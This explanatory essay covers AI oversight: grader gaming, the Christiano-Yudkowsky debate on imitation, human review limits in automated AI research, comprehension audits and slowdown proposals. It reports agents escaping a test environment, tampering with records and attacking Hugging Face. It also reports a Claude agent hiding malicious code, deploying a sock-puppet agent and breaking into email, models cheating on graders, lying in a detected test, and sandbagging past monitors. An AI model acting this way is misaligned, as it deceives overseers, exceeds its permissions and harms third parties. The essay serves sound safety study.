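Suppose the overseer is a human predictor, H', and 1 in 10,000 possible answers is worthless but gets a perfect score from it. An AI that tries one answer will almost never find one of these. If it tries n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one of them is worthless but perfectly scored is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n, which is the compounding formula with attempts in place of calls. The chance is 0.1% for 10 attempts, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000, and training involves millions of attempts.

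H' may therefore be extremely accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor target for training, especially once it goes out of date.

Human labels can correct the mistake, but correction takes longer when labels are rarer. Suppose the AI uses a trick in 1% of episodes and H' needs 50 labeled examples of it to learn that people object. If people label 1 in 2,000 episodes, collecting those examples takes 10 million episodes, a tenth of the 100-million-episode run in the earlier budget. If they label 1 in 20,000, collecting them takes the entire run.

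A trick is easier to catch once the AI uses it in every episode. If people check 1 in 20,000 episodes, they would see 50 examples within a million episodes. Rare checks do the most harm when a trick works only occasionally, when the AI finds a new trick after each correction, or when people don't recognize the trick.

Kim and colleagues measured a related weakness in AI graders. They used one model's answers as the key for marking the other models' work. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it had made the same ones. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong.

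Training on these scores would teach a model that is better than the grader to make the grader's mistakes. If the grader is right 90% of the time, a model that copies all the grader's answers scores 100%, while a model that is always right scores 90%. Kim and colleagues only marked existing answers and did not train a model on the scores. Chen and Pan did train on a fixed judge's scores, and the judge became much less reliable.

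### Models that game their graders

Some AI agents now cheat deliberately when it helps them score well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment. According to Christiano's account in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), they tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a good grade. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

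*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email. An overseer that saw only whether the agent had completed the challenge would have rewarded all of this.

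Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on the worst training tasks it could find, many of them flawed or impossible, to see what it would learn. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the regular model in other situations. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

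The damage stayed within graded tasks. That is limited reassurance in a loop that trains by reward, because the overseer grades every answer that shapes the next version. A developer who tested a model with this damage in ordinary conversation would find nothing wrong with it.

Models can also reason about who is grading them. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, from The Cognitive Revolution, discusses a transcript in which a model correctly concluded that it was facing a disguised test of deception, then lied anyway. This ability could defeat counterfactual oversight, because a model that can tell whether a person or H' is grading it can satisfy the person on the checked cases and exploit H' on the rest.

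The newest models cheat less, but their rates are still high for a system that builds each answer from many others. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on tests by the safety company Gray Swan, which gave models an opportunity to cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other companies had rates in double figures. If each of ten calls gave the model one such opportunity, the chance of at least one cheat would be 8% at the lower rate and 34% at the higher one. Even if errors were independent, a three-way vote would break even at 0.35%, and both rates are above that.

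### Yudkowsky's objections to inexact imitation

Having an AI imitate a person is one way to keep it from gaming its score. Yudkowsky regarded this as the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach, but argued in 2018 that it loses most of its value if the imitation isn't exact.

His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A developer can easily test whether the program works, and can reward an AI for writing one that does. It is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as use the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would add no hidden extras, because the programmer wouldn't, but an AI rewarded only for a working program might add them.

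Yudkowsky thinks that whether an inexact imitation is safe depends on how it differs from the person. One that behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points should still be fairly safe, but one that is only close enough that people can't tell the difference could have any flaw that people can't detect.

He also argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than doing the person's task well. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would need all of that person's abilities as well as its own, and would probably be smarter than anyone alive. The developer would then need a dangerously powerful AI before starting the safe method.

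Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He expected the imitations to make plenty of mistakes and wanted to ensure that these came only from incompetence. He proposed using informed oversight to look for unwanted side effects, and other methods to search for situations where the agent was likely to behave badly. He conceded that if either part proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

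Yudkowsky's most specific objection concerns human time. An idea they had discussed was to train a million different predictors of a person, compare their predictions and consult the person wherever they disagreed. Any predictor that turned out to be wrong too often would be dropped. Suppose a bad predictor puts only one-millionth of its probability on harmful messages and otherwise predicts as well as an honest one. Each real human answer then makes it look only a millionth less likely to be honest. After n answers, the odds in its favor have fallen by this factor:

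```
(1 − 0.000001)^n ≈ e^(−n / 1,000,000)
```

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the bad predictor takes 7 million answers. With a million predictors, some will look good by luck, so Yudkowsky put the requirement at 14 million. Each answer takes one person a working day of thought, so 14 million answers would take about 56,000 people a year.

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a clever method would need only a small fixed number of answers for each bad predictor. He gave no method in his reply, and for other reasons he had already become pessimistic about using a large set of predictors. Yudkowsky would have been interested in a scheme that ran 20 times slower than its competitors, but Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly fatal.

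Yudkowsky was right that imitation would be far from exact, as Peng and colleagues found when they used language models to predict individual people's answers. Christiano's proposed overseer therefore has to notice what the imitation gets wrong. OpenAI's monitors did not notice when GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research, but one failure by one company's monitors doesn't prove that better oversight is impossible.

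### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano has since become much more worried about training by reward. He helped invent one form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In BetaKit's October 2026 article *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he describes that technique as extremely difficult to scale and expects it to break down at some point.

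In November, he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He would put the chance at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He doesn't expect them to go that fast, so he thinks the real risk is lower, but still exceptionally high. He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion. In September, he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three, according to Infobae.

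He argues that training moves a model towards whatever earns a high score, which may not be what people wanted. When developers penalize cheating, the model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. It may then treat the rules, and the people who enforce them, as obstacles.

Penalties for cheating can backfire. Suppose a model has 1,000 ways to cheat and its overseer can recognize 900 of them. Penalties teach the model to avoid those 900, but the other 100 still earn full reward, so training reinforces them. The overseer's records will show cheating falling to zero, even if the model cheats as often as before. More judgments from the same overseer won't help, because it can't recognize the cheating that remains.

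Christiano's warning is about training by reward in general, not iterated amplification in particular. The loop was supposed to solve this problem by making the overseer stronger in every round, so that it misses fewer ways to cheat. But each stronger overseer is also a product of training. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they will have to rely on AI to review other AI. If the AI reviewers have learned to hide their own cheating, people will have no trustworthy helper to reveal it.

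## Human review as the speed limit of automated AI research

AI companies already rely on AI to review other AI, because their models now do much of the research that produces the next models. A researcher picks a goal, splits the work among copies of the current model and decides what to do with the results. This closely resembles Amplify(H, A), and the resulting stronger AI becomes the helper in the next round.

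The two loops train the next model on different things. In iterated amplification, it learns from the overseer's answers or judgments. In automated research, the human researcher and the copies write training code, build datasets and run experiments, and the next model trains on the resulting data and rewards. It doesn't learn how the researcher split the task, and the researcher's judgment affects it only through decisions such as which idea to try at a larger scale.

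Much of this research can also be scored automatically, for example by whether code passes its tests or an experiment lowers a model's error. As with AlphaGo Zero, training against such scores can improve capability with very little human judgment. But the scores don't show whether a change to the training code has also made the model more willing to deceive people. A company that stopped reading its models' work could keep making progress without noticing such a change.

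### What the companies report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic's share was above 80% in May 2026. The company expects that if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

The share of code is a poor measure of who directs the work, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads. In August 2026 the estimate was 26%. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result without understanding it.

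OpenAI measures how often its agents finish a research task without help. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* give these figures, with spending at list prices:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
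| Tasks of two to four hours completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily AI spending, median researcher | $1,500 (September) | $2,400 |
| Daily AI spending, 90th percentile | $11,000 (September) | $23,000 |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers now delegate different tasks than they did in March, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

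People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came two months later, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

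### How thinly human attention is spread

In October, each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per calendar day, or about 319 hours a week. This was 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who worked 40 hours a week and did nothing but review would have seven and a half minutes for each hour of agent work, down from 83 minutes in May. At that rate of growth, agent time doubles about every six weeks, so the time needed to review an hour of it would have to halve just as often for people to keep up.

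Money is no longer the main obstacle to human review for the heaviest users. If OpenAI followed Christiano's rule of thumb and matched its AI spending with human judgment at $300 an hour, the median researcher's $2,400 would pay for a full day of review. The $23,000 at the 90th percentile would pay for 77 hours, or more than nine people reviewing full time. List prices overstate what OpenAI's computing costs it, but even at half the price, a company would struggle to find enough reviewers who understand the work.

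Researchers divide these hours between helping agents that get stuck and checking work that looks finished. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct. If a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks, agents will complete four or five of them properly, but the researcher may have to check all ten to find out which.

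In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks people will need to help agents for longer than many forecasters expect. He argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. Even if he is right, as agents improve, people will spend less time helping them and more time checking their work, because more of it will look finished.

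Agents also save people time. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in an internal channel for technical help, and one team has ended its office hours for helping others with experiments. Public statements from researchers suggest that much of the saved time doesn't go into review. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, said there was no real choice but to have a second copy of Astra read the first copy's output, and that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

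### Review comments in open-source projects

AI companies don't publish how carefully people review their code, but open-source projects leave a public record. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents came into common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

On GitHub, which hosts these projects, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, and other people can review it and comment on particular lines before it becomes part of the project. The researchers counted reviews and comments made within eight weeks of each proposal. They left out bots and developers reviewing their own work, and counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request so that a few long discussions would not distort the result. To identify AI use, they looked for traces that coding tools leave, such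 as a note naming Claude as co-author. By spring 2026, 17% of pull requests had such traces. The true share of pull requests made with AI is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

Contributors were producing far more code. Among 337 people who contributed regularly in every period, the median amount rose by 183%. It rose by 202% for those whose work showed traces of AI and by 132% for the rest. This is what happened to review:

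| Pull requests | Share reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Share reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Traces of AI | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The high-volume accounts are 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, with or without AI. Their review rate fell less than it first appears. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026. The gap between pull requests with and without AI traces also disappears when larger teams get more weight.

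People still opened about as large a share of ordinary pull requests as before, but commented much less per line. Excluding the high-volume accounts, reviewers made about 19,600 comments on 5 million lines of reviewed code in March 2024, and about 36,600 comments on 21 million lines in June 2026. Comments nearly doubled, but the amount of code quadrupled, growing faster than people's capacity to review it.

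Among pull requests with no trace of AI, larger size accounts for nearly two-thirds of the fall in comments per line, and the rest comes from reviewers commenting less on each pull request. The average reviewed pull request in this group grew from 371 lines to 603 between those two months, while the average number of comments fell from 1.45 to 1.10.

The result fits the idea that reviewers are overloaded, but other explanations are possible. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, and the line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read. AI code reviewers may also catch problems before a person does. By October 2025, when AI tools left traces in only about 3% of all pull requests, comments on pull requests without such traces had already fallen by 28%. Some of the other 97% must have contained AI-written code, but the study can't show how much.

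### Auditing a sample for understanding

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether anyone still understands the work. Independent experts choose a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it for up to about 90 minutes, as in a thesis defense. Contributors can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. Together, they must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably.

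If they fail, the company has to pause every release that depends on the work until someone understands it. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its right to release anything.

In one of the paper's fictional examples, a program tests different training settings and automatically promotes the model with the best combined score. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team lead explains the design well and tells the auditors that the program excludes any run that stops early. A colleague then opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore have won, and nobody knows whether one did. The team fails, although people had reviewed every pull request and the code had passed all its tests.

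The number of audits depends on how common such failures are. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail. A random audit finds no failure with probability 1 − f, and n audits all find none with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For the chance of detecting at least one failure to be d, that probability must equal 1 − d:

```
(1 − f)^n = 1 − d

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)
```

With f = 25% and d = 99%, n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01. Sixteen audits would fall just short of 99%, so the paper gives 17. The first three rows below match the paper's table, and the last applies the same formula to a rarer failure:

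| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

As with other random checks, these numbers don't depend on how much the company produces, so more AI output doesn't require more audits.

The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose would need two auditors for about three months to complete 22 audits. It would take 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours from the company's staff, or about 52 hours per audit. Seventeen audits would take roughly 890 hours. Detecting a 1% failure rate with the same confidence would take 24,000 hours, so when failures are rare, the paper recommends using warning signs, such as a sudden drop in review comments, to choose which contributions to audit.

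The formula assumes that auditors choose what to check at random and that failures are independent. Independence matters most if auditors save time by visiting only a few teams. Suppose a quarter of the teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. Twenty audits spread randomly across the company would find at least one failure 99.7% of the time. Five audits in each of four random teams would do so only 68% of the time, because every audit within a team gives the same result.

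The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognize only half, each audit's chance of catching one drops from 25% to 12.5%, and 99% detection takes 35 audits instead of 17. Finding one failure also doesn't show how common failures are, because a company in which only 5% of contributions would fail still has a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits.

Audits themselves take little human time, but since auditors could choose any contribution at short notice, someone has to understand all of them, and that work grows with AI output. The proposal is meant to force a company to produce no more than its people can follow, which is also why a company in a race would want to weaken it. Using AI may also make the work harder to follow. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood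 it less well, without saving significant time on average.

Companies could also coach staff to pass without real understanding, or choose lenient auditors. To prevent this, the paper proposes giving short notice, asking follow-up questions, protecting staff who admit to gaps, and using auditors the company doesn't select. These measures depend on access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

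Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot that found no gaps would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff understood their work or that the audit couldn't detect gaps. Passing also doesn't mean the work is right. In the paper's other example, an engineer whose analysis is flawed passes because they can see the flaw when the auditors ask about it.

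### Slowing the loop

The other response is to give people more time. In September, Anthropic's CEO argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

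In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that improves itself. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could get longer over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026). Research on alignment and security is exempt.

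In the notation of iterated amplification, the wait comes after A[n] exists and before Amplify(H, A[n]) starts work on A[n+1]. That is a good time to look for mistakes because they haven't yet reached a successor. The exemption also helps because it lets people keep using the new model for safety research during the wait, which is how they discovered GPT-6 Astra's underperformance.

A waiting period may delay superintelligence by much less than Amodei hopes. He argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, about twice the length of a single wait, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.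 The delays are short because the company continues its research during each wait with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

These figures depend on the forecasting model, but something similar has happened at OpenAI. In August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted where researchers could run it. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers switched to other models, which used 17.2% more computing power than before, making up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that total use fell by only about 2%.

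Waiting can still be useful, because it means doing research with an older model that people have had longer to test. But it doesn't reduce the amount of work people have to review, since copies of the older model can produce just as much.

OpenAI ties the pace to evidence instead of a fixed number of days. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A review can hold back a dangerous model for as long as necessary, whereas a 60-day wait ends even if the problem is unsolved. But a review can also end too early, because the company that wants to use the model decides what counts as enough evidence, and the people who assess that evidence are short of time for the same reasons as everyone else.

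A fixed wait should be easier for outsiders to check, but only if they can see it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when the 14 days start or end, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as exempt safety research. The same problem applies to Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Embedded evaluators could check both if they had enough access.

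A company that waits also loses some of its lead. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Amodei has said that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. If a company waits 60 days on its own, its rivals can use their newest models in the meantime, so it has good reason to wait only 14 days, or not at all, unless a law requires all of them to wait.

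An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead could last, so it would require an agreement with China. If China refused to agree and raced ahead, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.
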